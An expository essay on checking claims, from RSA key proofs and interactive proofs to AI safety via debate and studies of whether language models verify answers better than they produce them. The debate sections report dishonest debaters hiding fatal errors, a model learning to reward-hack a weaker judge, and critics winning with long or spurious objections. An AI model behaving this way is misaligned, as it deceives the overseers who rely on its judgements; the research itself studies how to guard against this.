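An owner can prove a lot about a number *N* by showing square roots. We call *x* a square modulo *N* if some number's square leaves remainder *x* when divided by *N*. Of the 12 remainders that share no factor with 21, three are squares: 1, 4 and 16. For 105, which is 3 × 5 × 7, only 6 out of 48 are. A quarter of these remainders are squares if an odd *N* has two different prime factors, and at most an eighth are if it has more. Someone who knows the factors can find square roots quickly, but nobody knows a fast way to find them without the factors.

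Early protocols used this to estimate the share of squares, which took thousands of random numbers. Van de Graaf and Peralta reduced the number to 100 in *A Simple and Secure Way to Show the Validity of Your Public Key* (1987) by using the Jacobi symbol. For a remainder that shares no factor with *N*, this symbol is +1 or −1, and anyone can calculate it without the factors, using a method much like Euclid's algorithm.

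Modulo 21, the remainders with symbol +1 are 1, 4, 5, 16, 17 and 20. Each is either a square (1, 4 and 16) or 21 minus a square (5 = 21 − 16, 17 = 21 − 4 and 20 = 21 − 1). When *N* is a product of two different primes that each leave remainder 3 on division by 4, every remainder with symbol +1 is either a square or *N* minus a square. Modulo 105, this is true of only 12 of the 24 remainders with symbol +1.

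The protocol works as follows:

1. The recipient checks that *N* leaves remainder 1 on division by 4 and is not a square or a power of a prime.
2. A source of randomness that both sides trust supplies 100 remainders with symbol +1 and 100 random signs.
3. For each remainder *x*, the owner shows a square root of either *x* or *N* − *x*. The root's own Jacobi symbol has to match the random sign.
4. The recipient squares the roots and checks their symbols.

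Checking the signs detects numbers such as 45 = 3² × 5, for which either *x* or *N* − *x* is always a square. Modulo 45, the square roots of 4 are 2, 7, 38 and 43. All have symbol −1, so the owner can't supply a root with symbol +1. Modulo 21, the square roots of 4 are 2, 5, 16 and 19, of which two have symbol +1 and two have symbol −1.

If *N* has the wrong form, the owner fails each round with probability at least one half, so the chance of passing all 100 is less than 1 in 10³⁰. The protocol proves that *N* equals *P*^*r* × *Q*^*s*, where *P* and *Q* are different primes that leave remainder 3 on division by 4, and *r* and *s* are odd. This isn't quite the same as being a semiprime. For example, 189 = 3³ × 7 passes every round although it has four prime factors, and the semiprime 65 = 5 × 13 fails because its primes leave remainder 1.

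The roots don't help anyone find the factors, because anyone could forge a record of the protocol without knowing the factors. A forger picks the roots first, squares them, and tosses a coin each time to decide whether to write down the square or *N* minus the square. The forgery looks exactly like a genuine record, but it doesn't prove that the forger knows the factors, because proving that requires finding roots for numbers that somebody else supplied.

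The recipient mustn't choose the numbers either. Suppose the recipient squares 2 and asks for a square root of 4 modulo 21. If the owner replies with 5, the recipient can compute 5² − 2² = (5 − 2)(5 + 2) = 3 × 7, which gives the factors of 21.

#### Proofs that a key owner can publish

Goldberg, Reyzin and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Noninteractive Certification of RSA Moduli and Beyond*, divide the task into two proofs. One shows that an odd *N* has exactly two different prime factors, whatever remainders they leave on division by 4. The owner receives about 2,840 random remainders modulo *N* with Jacobi symbol +1 and provides a square root modulo *N* for each one that has one. About half have square roots if *N* is a product of two different primes, and at most a quarter do if *N* has three or more different prime factors. The recipient accepts if the owner provides roots for at least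 three eighths of the remainders. The chance of accepting an *N* with three or more different prime factors is at most 1 in 2¹²⁸.

The other proof shows that no prime divides *N* twice. The owner provides *N*th roots, modulo *N*, of random numbers. If *N* is 15, every remainder has such a root, but if *N* is 9, only 0, 1 and 8 do. An owner whose *N* has a repeated factor will therefore soon be given a number with no root. Once the recipient has ruled out small factors, eight roots are enough.

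Together, the two proofs establish that *N* is a product of two different primes, but they can't certify every such product. When *N* is 21, for example, the owner may be unable to supply the roots, because 3 divides 7 − 1. This never happens when the two primes have equal length, as they do in real keys.

In *Hashing solutions instead of generating problems*, Auerbach and Poettering (2018) had designed proofs of similar properties that take one message in each direction. The key's owner still has to answer every recipient. Goldberg and colleagues instead use a hash function to calculate the random numbers from *N* itself, so the owner can publish one proof alongside the key and anyone can check it later.

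Sometimes the recipient needs evidence of a different property. TumbleBit is a Bitcoin payment system whose operator sells solutions to puzzles based on an RSA key. If the key is malformed, a puzzle can have two solutions, only one of which releases the payee's money, and the operator can sell the other one. Goldberg and colleagues therefore give a separate proof that each puzzle has exactly one solution. The proof takes about a quarter of a second to make and 0.7 seconds to check for a 2,048-bit key.

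None of these proofs shows that a number is hard to factor. Van de Graaf and Peralta's protocol accepts 21.

### Programs that come with a proof

A program's author can supply evidence too. In 1996 George Necula and Peter Lee proposed proof-carrying code, in which a program comes with a proof that it obeys the recipient's safety rules. Their early examples were packet filters, which select network traffic. In Linux, eBPF programs now do this, among other jobs.

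Suppose the rule is that a program may read only the message it receives, which has *n* characters numbered from 0 to *n* − 1. The author sends this program:

```
i = 0
while i < n:
    read message[i]
    i = i + 1
```

The author also supplies a fact that stays true on every pass, which is that *i* is at least 0. The recipient's software then works out what the proof has to establish:

- At the start, *i* is at least 0.
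- If *i* is at least 0, so is *i* + 1.
- If *i* is at least 0 and less than *n*, then character *i* is inside the message.

The proof shows why each statement is true, and a small program called a proof checker confirms that every step follows from the accepted rules. If the recipient also requires the author's program to stop, the author can add *n* − *i* as a ranking function.

Suppose an adversary changes `<` to `<=` and keeps the old proof. The third statement then covers every *i* up to and including *n*. It is false when *i* equals *n*, so no proof of it will pass.

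The recipient of a program that comes with a safety proof doesn't have to trust its author, only the safety rules, the proof checker and the software that works out what to prove. The eBPF verifier gets no such proof and has to find its own argument that a program is safe, so it rejects a loop that counts to ten million. A proof checker could accept the same loop if the author supplied a proof, because one ranking function covers every pass.

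Rice's theorem still limits the author, who has to find the proof. No algorithm can find a proof for every safe program, and some safe programs have no proof under the chosen rules. A proof can also be much longer than the program, and it covers only the properties in the safety rules.

### Asking questions

Some claims have no known short proof that the maker can hand over, but a checker may still be able to confirm them by asking the maker unpredictable questions.

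A prover can convince a checker that two graphs are not isomorphic by answering a series of questions. Suppose the prover claims that a hexagon and a pair of separate triangles are not isomorphic. The checker secretly picks one of the two graphs at random, relabels its points at random, and asks which graph it was. If the claim is true, a prover with enough computing power can always tell. If the two graphs were isomorphic, the relabelled graph would give no clue to which one the checker had picked, so the prover could only guess. A prover making a false claim would pass 20 rounds about once in a million attempts. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson devised this test in the 1980s, and it works for graphs of any size.

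#### Checking a count

An earlier section left open how to check a claim that exactly a million settings of 100 switches make a device fail. The sum-check protocol, which grew out of work by Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan in 1989 and 1990, can check such a claim. The formula "*x* or *y*" is an example small enough to work through by hand.

We first replace the formula with *f*(*x*, *y*) = *x* + *y* − *xy*. This equals 1 if at least one of *x* and *y* is 1, and 0 if both are 0, so adding up *f* over the four settings counts the ones that satisfy the formula. The checker will also use values of *f* at numbers other than 0 and 1. All arithmetic is modulo 97, so only remainders on division by 97 matter.

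1. The prover claims that the count is 3.
2. The prover sends *X* + 1, which is supposed to be *f*(*X*, 0) + *f*(*X*, 1). The checker puts in 0 and 1, gets 1 and 2, and confirms that they add up to 3.
3. The checker picks a random number from 0 to 96, say 5. Putting 5 into *X* + 1 gives 6, so the prover now has to show that *f*(5, 0) + *f*(5, 1) is 6.
4. The prover sends 5 − 4*Y*, which is supposed to be *f*(5, *Y*). Putting in 0 and 1 gives 5 and 1, which add up to 6.
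5. The checker picks another random number, say 10. The prover's formula gives 5 − 40 = −35, which is 62 modulo 97. The checker works out *f*(5, 10) directly, also gets 5 + 10 − 50 = −35, and accepts.

Suppose the prover claims that the count is 4. Sending *X* + 1 would fail at once, because its values at 0 and 1 add up to 3. The prover has to send a formula whose values add up to 4, such as 2*X* + 1, which gives 1 and 3. But two different formulas of this kind agree for at most one value of *X*, and these two agree only at 0.

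If the checker picks 5, the prover has to defend 11, when the true value is 6. The prover might then send 5 + *Y*, which passes the next test because 5 + 6 = 11. This formula agrees with the true one, 5 − 4*Y*, only at 0. If the checker then picks 10, the prover's formula gives 15 but *f*(5, 10) is 62, so the checker rejects the claim. The checker accepts a false claim only if one of the two random numbers is a value where a false formula agrees with the true one. The chance of that is at most 2/97, or about 2 per cent.

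The prover must send each formula before learning the next random number. A prover who knew that the next number was 5 could send 44*X* + 77. Modulo 97, its values at 0 and 1 add up to 4, and its value at 5 is 6, the same as the correct formula's. The prover could then answer truthfully for the remaining rounds, and the checker would wrongly accept a count of 4. Primality tests that make predictable choices have the same weakness.

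For 100 switches, the conversation takes 100 rounds. The messages contain higher powers, so a false one can agree with the truth in more places, but using a larger prime offsets this. With 400 conditions and a 40-digit prime, a false count passes less than once in 10³⁴ attempts. The prime must also be larger than the number of settings, or two different counts could leave the same remainder.

The checker does little work and calculates *f* only once. But the protocol doesn't make the count easy for the prover to find. The obvious way to calculate the first message is to add up 2⁹⁹ terms for each value of *X*.

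#### How far questioning can go

IP, short for "interactive proof", is the class of yes/no problems that a checker can settle by questioning a prover with unlimited computing power. The checker runs in polynomial time and makes random choices. If the answer is yes, some prover can convince the checker of this with high probability, and if the answer is no, any prover has only a small chance of doing so.

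In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that IP = PSPACE. Questioning the maker can therefore settle whether the first player can force a win in the switch game from an earlier section, even with 100 switches. To turn the game into a number, we write the formula as a polynomial, as before, then add over the two settings of each switch the first player controls and multiply over the two settings of each switch the second player controls. For the three-switch game this gives 2. Any result above 0 means the first player can force a win, because a sum here is above 0 if at least one term is, while a product is above 0 only if all its factors are. A longer version of the sum-check protocol then verifies the number.

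A checker questioning a single prover can't verify answers to problems outside PSPACE, because an algorithm could work through every possible conversation one at a time, reusing the same memory.

Several provers can prove more if they can't communicate with one another, just as a detective learns more by questioning suspects in separate rooms. The provers may also share entangled quantum particles. Entanglement makes measurements of separate particles agree in ways that no plan made in advance could achieve, but it doesn't let the provers send messages. MIP\* is the class of problems that a polynomial-time checker can settle by questioning such provers. RE is the class of problems whose "yes" answers a finite computation can confirm. *The Connes Embedding Problem* (2021) explains that the halting problem is complete for RE, meaning that it is in RE and every other problem in RE reduces to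 it.

In 2020 Ji and colleagues proved that MIP\* = RE. *MIPco=coRE* (2025) explains that this lets us turn any program into a game in which the checker questions the provers and decides whether they win. The provers' best chance of winning, called the game's value, is 1 if the program halts and below 1/2 if it never does.

Provers can therefore convince a checker that a program halts even if the program takes far too long for the checker to run, which a step count alone can't do.

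The theorem doesn't provide a matching proof that a program runs for ever. Provers who keep losing may have a program that never halts, or they may just be playing badly. No algorithm can approximate the value of every such game, because that would decide the halting problem.

*MIPco=coRE* claims a corresponding result for programs that never halt. Its provers use a more general mathematical model of entanglement, which allows correlations that no finite quantum system can approximate. The result doesn't provide a practical test for endless loops.

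### Setting two AI systems against each other

An AI system usually can't prove its answer the way a prover proves a count, because most questions people ask don't translate into polynomials. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a form of questioning that needs no algebra. Two AI systems play a zero-sum game in which they argue for different answers in short statements, and a human judges which gave the most true and useful information.

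The switch game shows why this might work. One debater claims that the first player can force a win, the other denies it, and they play the game to settle the matter. With 100 switches, they make 100 moves, and the judge only has to check whether the formula is true at the end. If both debaters play perfectly, the result shows who was right. Irving and colleagues point out that, in this idealised setting, a polynomial-time judge can answer any question in PSPACE with the help of a debate, but only questions in NP when given a single answer.

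They also ran a small experiment with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a classifier that saw only a few pixels, which the two debaters chose. With six pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent.

To play perfectly with 100 switches, a debater might have to explore 2¹⁰⁰ settings. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives protocols in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent who takes exponentially many. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* notes that that argument can be far too long to produce, even when the AI's own calculation is short.

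### Flaws that neither side can find

The usual way to avoid writing everything out is to debate recursively. One debater splits a claim into smaller claims, the opponent picks one to dispute, and they repeat this until the remaining claim is simple enough for a person to judge. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano reported that in tests with human debaters and judges, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem and had no solution to it.

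*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this problem with a semiprime. Suppose Alice tells Bob that a 2,048-bit number is prime, when it is really the product of two primes that Bob doesn't know and Alice may not know either. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob can run the Miller-Rabin test, so he knows that one of the ten claims is false. To win, he has to pick the range that contains the factor, then the right part of that range, and so on for about 308 rounds, until only one number is left. If he guesses, his chance of being right every time is about 1 in 10³⁰⁸.

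The question of whether the number is prime was easy, but Alice has replaced it with a question that neither side can answer.

#### Making the prover find the error

In prover-estimator debate, Alice still splits the claim into smaller ones, but Bob now estimates the probability that each is true instead of having to find the flaw. Alice then picks one of the smaller claims and says whether his estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If she is right about the direction, she earns a reward proportional to Bob's error. In the last round, a human judgment replaces Bob's estimates.

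In the example, Bob can give each of the ten claims a 90 per cent chance of being true. Whichever claim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob is off by only 10 percentage points. If she splits that range into ten again, he is off by about one point. Alice gains almost nothing from hiding the error, because she can't find it herself.

The guarantee for an honest Alice depends on two assumptions:

- **She knows the answers.** There is an algorithm available to her that correctly answers every smaller claim in her argument.
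- **Her argument is stable.** If each smaller answer is wrong with probability at most *ε*, the conclusion changes with probability at most *ρ* × *ε*, for some fairly small number *ρ*.

For example, suppose Alice claims that most studies of a drug found that it works, and two thirds of the studies did. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so *ρ* is 4. If 50 out of 99 studies are favourable, a single mistake is enough, and *ρ* is 50.

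Bob's guarantee doesn't need either assumption. If Alice's argument is dishonest, he can beat her on average, whether or not it is stable. But an honest Alice can lose if every argument she can find is unstable. In this respect the protocol resembles a sound checker. For example, Alice might correctly claim that a number is prime and argue that it has no factor in any of ten ranges. That argument is as unstable as a ten-part argument can be, since a factor in any one range would refute it, so she would have to support her claim in some other way.

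Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat the number of smaller claims as a fixed constant when they say that Bob needs computing effort comparable to Alice's. The bound on his effort contains a factor of 2^(3*q*) for *q* claims, about a billion when *q* is 10. The honest prover's guaranteed reward can also be very small. With *ρ* equal to 4 and a recursion ten levels deep, it is about one four-millionth of the maximum. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and three of the authors have since corrected the error.

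#### A simpler protocol

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a successor. Bob can now either show that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or pick one of her smaller claims to dispute.

Suppose Alice claims that two thirds of the studies support her conclusion, when fewer than half do. She must then have misrepresented at least a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of those she cited in support. If Bob picks one of the cited studies at random, he has at least a 1 in 4 chance of catching her. If each study leads to a similar argument, for five levels in all, his chance is at least 1 in 1,024 per debate, and he can repeat the debate until he is almost certain to succeed. With 99 studies at each level, checking everything would mean examining 99⁵, or about 9.5 billion, claims.

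This protocol works for every question, not just on average, and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can use human judgment only by asking questions and using the answers. Extending debate to less stable arguments would require further assumptions about how people judge.

Even a perfect protocol would be only part of a case that an AI system is safe. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) sets out four claims such a case would need: the system has become good at debate, being good at debate makes it mostly honest, it stays honest once in use, and its users can tolerate some errors.

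### Tests of debate in 2026

Recent experiments show how real judges respond to arguments, but they don't test the theorems directly because their debates are simpler than these protocols.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, asked weaker AI models to judge stronger models' answers to programming and logic problems. The stronger model defended its own answer in both conditions, and in one of them a critic also gave an opinion. Adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three out of five pairs of models and made no difference in the other two. The improvement came mostly from the judge accepting fewer wrong answers.

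In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Further rounds of argument produced no measurable improvement. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

Debate may be more useful during training, when a model can learn to exploit its judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. Without a critic, the rewards kept rising while the answers got worse, because the model was learning to produce wrong answers that the judge would accept. With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7 per cent with a critic, 72.6 per cent without one, and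 77.3 per cent when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly.

This worked only after they limited the critic to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues think that, by default, training probably produces a critic that exploits the judge. They describe another 2026 experiment, by Wells and colleagues, in which accuracy rose but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

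In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had 507 people judge claims about unfamiliar science and technology. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after the debate. It didn't improve when people questioned a single AI system that argued for one side.

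With only two options, 57.6 per cent is not far above chance. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that increase, from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, was not statistically significant. Groups of people did better, reaching 65.3 per cent with a weighted vote.

Results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent. That drop could have been due to chance. Adding more AI judges didn't significantly improve their accuracy as a group.

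## Do language models check answers better than they produce them?

The AI judges in the debate experiments had another model's arguments to work with, but a language model checking an answer often has only the question and the proposed answer, which may be its own. Developers rely on this kind of checking when they have a model answer a question many times and keep, or train on, the answers it rates highest. Current models often judge answers better than they produce them, but the advantage varies greatly between tasks and shrinks when the producer and checker make the same mistakes.

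Producing here means answering a question that someone else has set. Checking covers more than one task. A model that judges a mathematical proof can go through it line by line and use it as evidence. If the model is asked whether Paris is the capital of France, it is given only the claim and has to recognise it as true.

### Measuring the gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) defined the generation-verification gap in *Mind the Gap*, and later studies have adopted it. A model answers each question many times (128 in their experiments), scores every answer, and discards those with low scores. The gap is the accuracy of the answers it keeps minus the accuracy of all its answers.

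Suppose a model answers one question 100 times and is right 60 times. Here is how four checkers might do:

| Checker | Right answers kept (of 60) | Wrong answers kept (of 40) | Accuracy of kept answers | Gap (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Perfect | 60 | 0 | 100% | 40 |
| Useful | 54 | 12 | 82% | 22 |
| Shares the producer's errors | 54 | 36 | 60% | 0 |
| Favours wrong answers | 30 | 30 | 50% | −10 |

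The third checker keeps 90 per cent of the right answers and 90 per cent of the wrong ones, so the proportion of right answers doesn't change. This could happen if all 40 wrong answers come from one mistake, such as treating 91 as prime. A model that repeats the mistake when checking will score those answers as highly as the right ones.

The gap also depends on how often the producer is right. A model that is right 99 per cent of the time can gain at most one percentage point, however well it checks. Song and colleagues therefore also use a relative gap, which divides the gain by the room for improvement. For the useful checker, this is 22 out of 40, or 55 per cent. The gap can also shrink as a model gets better at producing answers. In *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), small models trained with the help of one another's answers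 gained 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points in accuracy, while the average gap shrank by 26 to 40 per cent.

Another version of the measure keeps only the highest-rated of *N* answers. In a simulation, *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) found that the gain from this selection is proportional to the correlation between the checker's scores and the answers' true quality. With a correlation of 0.5, picking the highest-rated of 4,096 answers gave about half the gain that a perfect checker would.

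Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, applied this version to short stories. Two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, each compared their own drafts in pairs and picked a favourite. The chosen draft tended to beat a single draft, and the advantage grew with the number of drafts and was larger for Qwen3-8B. However, another model, GPT-5.2, judged the final quality, so the result partly measures whether the models' preferences agree.

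### Trivia and Sudoku

Song and colleagues tested open models with up to 72 billion parameters. On mathematics problems, medium-sized and large models could improve their results by scoring their answers with written reasons and then filtering the answers by score. The smallest models mostly gained nothing, and filtering sometimes made their results worse. The table gives accuracies and gaps for the Qwen-2 models on two other tasks.

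| Parameters | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gap (points) | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap (points) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.5 billion | 13.9% | 0.0 | 0.6% | 0.0 |
| 7 billion | 29.1% | 0.8 | 2.1% | −0.1 |
| 72 billion | 41.5% | 0.3 | 8.8% | 17.0 |

Song and colleagues suggest that checking adds little on trivia because a model has either learned the fact or it hasn't. It is more surprising that only the largest models benefited on Sudoku, since the puzzles were four-by-four, with just 12 groups of four cells to check. Song and colleagues suspect that, during training, the smaller models had seen plenty of mathematics being checked but very little Sudoku.

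They also paired different producers and checkers. Larger checkers brought larger gains, but gains fell as the producer got larger, because its errors were harder to detect. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that weak models often make obvious errors, such as contradicting themselves, and that stronger models do so less, which likely explains why their errors are harder to detect.

An earlier study, however, seems to suggest that language models produce answers better than they check them. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 language datasets. Each task had two forms, writing a response and picking the correct one from a list. On 10 of the datasets, at least one of the models did better than people at writing but worse at picking.

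That claim is relative to people. A model could be better at picking than at writing and still fit the pattern, as long as people were even better at picking. So the study doesn't contradict the gaps that Song and colleagues measured a year later. It also showed that a checking score depends on how subtle the wrong answers are. GPT-4 picked the correct summary of a news article every time when the alternatives were obviously wrong, but only 19 per cent of the time when they were subtly wrong.

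### Finding the wrong step in a proof

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested checkers on subtle errors that models had made naturally. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 attempted 80 recent problems from competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad, most of which had no short answer to compare with a key. The researchers kept 200 solutions, containing 1,860 steps. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours annotating the steps and marked 1,080 of them (58 per cent) as correct. A step that relied on an earlier mistake counted as wrong, even if its own reasoning was valid.

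The three models then judged their own solutions. A solution's solve rate is the share of its steps that the annotators marked correct, and its verification rate is the share on which the model's verdict matched theirs. Each model's verification rate was higher than its solve rate on all but a few problems, and Pandit and colleagues conclude that verifying a solution tends to be easier than generating it.

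This comparison is a weak test, because a program that calls every step correct agrees with the annotators on exactly the correct steps, so its verification rate equals the solve rate. A checker beats the solve rate if it rejects more wrong steps than correct ones. The next table covers all 1,860 steps, including those by other models, and its last column is calculated from the other two.

| Checker | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps caught | Agreement with annotators |
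|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Always says "correct" | 100% | 0% | 58.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 14.1% | 63.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 43.7% | 74.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2% | 78.6% | 84.1% |
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 78.7% | 87.8% |

GPT-4.1 scores about five points higher than a program that always outputs "correct", although it misses 86 per cent of the errors. The weaker checkers in the study failed by accepting almost everything.

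GPT-5 was a far better checker. Its published rates for whole solutions imply that it accepted 36 of the 42 fully correct ones and only 10 of the 158 with an error. Keeping only the solutions it accepted would raise the share of correct ones from 21 to 78 per cent. Some of that gain would come from dropping harder problems, so it isn't comparable with gains from choosing among answers to the same question. But when GPT-5 was asked for the first wrong step, it identified it correctly in only 63 per cent of the flawed solutions.

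Gemini 2.5 Pro caught a smaller share of the errors in its own solutions than in those of the other two models. It may tend to overlook its own mistakes, or those mistakes may have been harder to spot, since GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions.

### Do models overlook their own mistakes?

*Verification Mirage* (2026) separated these two explanations using questions about medical images. Six models judged the same set of wrong answers, which the six had produced between them, without being told which model had produced each one. The odds of a model accepting a wrong answer were higher if the answer was its own, even after adjusting for some checkers being more lenient and some models' errors being harder to spot.

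Models from the same family also seem to share errors. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) tested 37 models on nine datasets and found that filtering helped little when a model checked its own answers or those of another model in the same family, because it accepted too many wrong ones.

The problem persists in newer models. *TCS-BENCH* (2026) asks models to prove results from research in theoretical computer science. When Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted one of its own proofs, its repeated checks all agreed in 93.4 per cent of cases, so repeating the check gave little sign of which accepted proofs might be wrong. Critiques by other models were more informative. They would rate a correct proof above an incorrect one about 85 to 90 per cent of the time.

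In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) tested how well GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four smaller models checked Olympiad-level proofs that experts had graded. Average balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to correct and flawed proofs and is 50 per cent for random guessing, ranged from 76.6 to 87.7 per cent. Checkers commonly failed either by repeating a proof's faulty reasoning and endorsing it, or by silently supplying a missing argument and then passing the proof as complete.

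Checking scores depended heavily on the wording of the request, as well as on the model's ability. One strict set of instructions led models to reject many correct proofs. Another made use of the second failure by asking the model to repair the proof and reject it if the repairs were substantial. Combining 12 verdicts obtained with varied instructions raised one small model's balanced accuracy from 75.5 to 85.2 per cent on one dataset.

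The model that produces the best answers may not be the best at checking them. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) found that models' strengths in writing advanced proofs did not match their strengths in checking them, and that leading models missed critical errors. There was another mismatch in the termination tests described in an earlier section, where models often predicted correctly that a program runs for ever but gave an invalid witness.

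A model can still usefully check its own work if it has something new to work with. *VeriHarness* (2026) suggests that it may help for a checker to investigate where several attempts disagree, concentrate on one claim, look up a source or redo a calculation. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) cites earlier findings that a model reconsidering the same evidence in the same conversation tends to repeat its error.

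### How a gap opens and closes for facts

It is hard to tell how often a real fact appeared in a model's training data. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, avoided this problem by inventing 150 facts, for example that "Hoibalbali" cures "Blue Striped Axzazari" disease. They trained open models from four families, at two sizes each, on ten paraphrases of every fact. They then asked the models what cures the disease, whether Hoibalbali does, and whether some other invented substance does.

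All the models learned to verify the facts before they could produce them. With more training, production usually caught up, though one small model kept a gap throughout. After the models were then trained on unrelated facts, their ability to produce the original facts collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly and levelled off higher, so the gap reopened.

In a third stage, they changed the answers and trained the models on the new versions. The models then produced the new answers, but when asked to verify, they accepted both the new and old answers, so they were worse at checking than at producing. The training text had never stated that the old answers were wrong, as is common when facts change in the real world.

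These results seem to conflict with the near-zero trivia gap that Song and colleagues found, but in that study each model judged its own answers, while Davidson and colleagues supplied the alternatives. A model may reject somebody else's wrong answer more easily than its own.

Davidson and colleagues looked for the same pattern in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models, using share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. For obscure facts, the models could neither produce nor verify the answer. For somewhat better-known facts, they verified answers more reliably than they produced them, and for well-known ones they could do both. They never reached the point of doing both for lottery numbers. More reasoning did not close the gap between verifying and producing.

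On basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score half the time. It accepted a correct score 80 per cent of the time and rejected a wrong one 88 per cent of the time. Guessing would get half of the yes-or-no questions right and almost none of the scores, so we can't just subtract one figure from the other. A dispute gives a better idea of what checking adds. If Alice proposes the right score and Bob a wrong one, and the two verdicts are independent, the model accepts only Alice's score 70 per cent of the time, only Bob's 2.4 per cent of the time, and both or neither the rest of the time.

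Asking a second company's model to check an answer helps less than it would if the two models' mistakes were unrelated. On questions about share prices, the GPT and Gemini models were each right more than 90 per cent of the time, but they failed on the same questions over twice as often as they would by chance.

### Why P versus NP doesn't predict these results

Davidson and colleagues say that one kind of gap between producing and checking answers, found in computational tasks, comes from the P versus NP distinction. They say that for many problems generating a solution is "provably harder" than checking one, but nobody has proved this for any problem in NP. Motwani and colleagues make the more careful claim that such problems must exist if P and NP differ.

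Even a proof that P and NP differ would not let us predict how a language model will score. P versus NP concerns worst-case difficulty, while the studies above measure models' average accuracy on test sets that researchers chose. An NP checker also rejects every witness offered for a false claim, and none of these models comes close to that.

The results don't follow the theory's categories either. Generalised Sudoku is NP-complete, but there are only 288 completed four-by-four grids, so a short program could solve any four-by-four puzzle by trying every grid. Small models gained nothing from checking solutions to these puzzles. Recalling an invented cure involves no difficult search, yet a gap between producing and checking the answer appeared and then disappeared during training, even though the question stayed the same.

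## Can people check AI work that they could not have done?

Language models that check one another's answers often make the same mistakes, so developers still need people to judge some of the work. This includes work that would have taken those people months or that they couldn't have done at all.

### The argument for delegating

Jan Leike argued for relying on such judgments in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), when he worked on alignment at OpenAI. He wanted AI systems to do alignment research while people concentrated on evaluating it. The systems wouldn't have to be fully trustworthy, because people would throw away anything they couldn't evaluate rigorously.

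The plan depends on work being easier to evaluate than to produce, which Leike thinks is true in many fields. Football fans can see which team is winning, though few of them could play at that level. Shoppers can compare two phones without knowing how to build either.

His most relevant example is peer review at NeurIPS, a large AI conference. He estimates that writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours and reviewing it takes about 12. When two committees reviewed the same papers, they agreed on whether to accept them 77 per cent of the time. If each committee accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would agree 62.5 per cent of the time. At the same acceptance rate but with 77 per cent agreement, each would reject about 46 per cent of the papers the other accepted. Reviewers learn something in 12 hours but miss a lot, and two committees can agree and both be wrong.

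AI can also help people judge work. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) imagined a language model that writes a large program with subtle bugs. People are bad at finding such bugs, but they can confirm one fairly easily if a second model points to the line and gives an input that makes the code fail. In an OpenAI experiment on summaries, people found about 50 per cent more flaws with a model's critiques than without them. Christiano makes the same argument about security holes, which AI systems could report and people could then confirm. Debate between AI systems also relies on people being able to confirm flaws that a model points out.

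Leike would repeat this in levels. An assistant trained on tasks that people can judge alone helps them judge harder tasks. They then use those harder tasks to train a better assistant, and so on. He acknowledged that it is hard to know when to trust the assistant, and that it might not find every bug.

### Flaws that nobody reports

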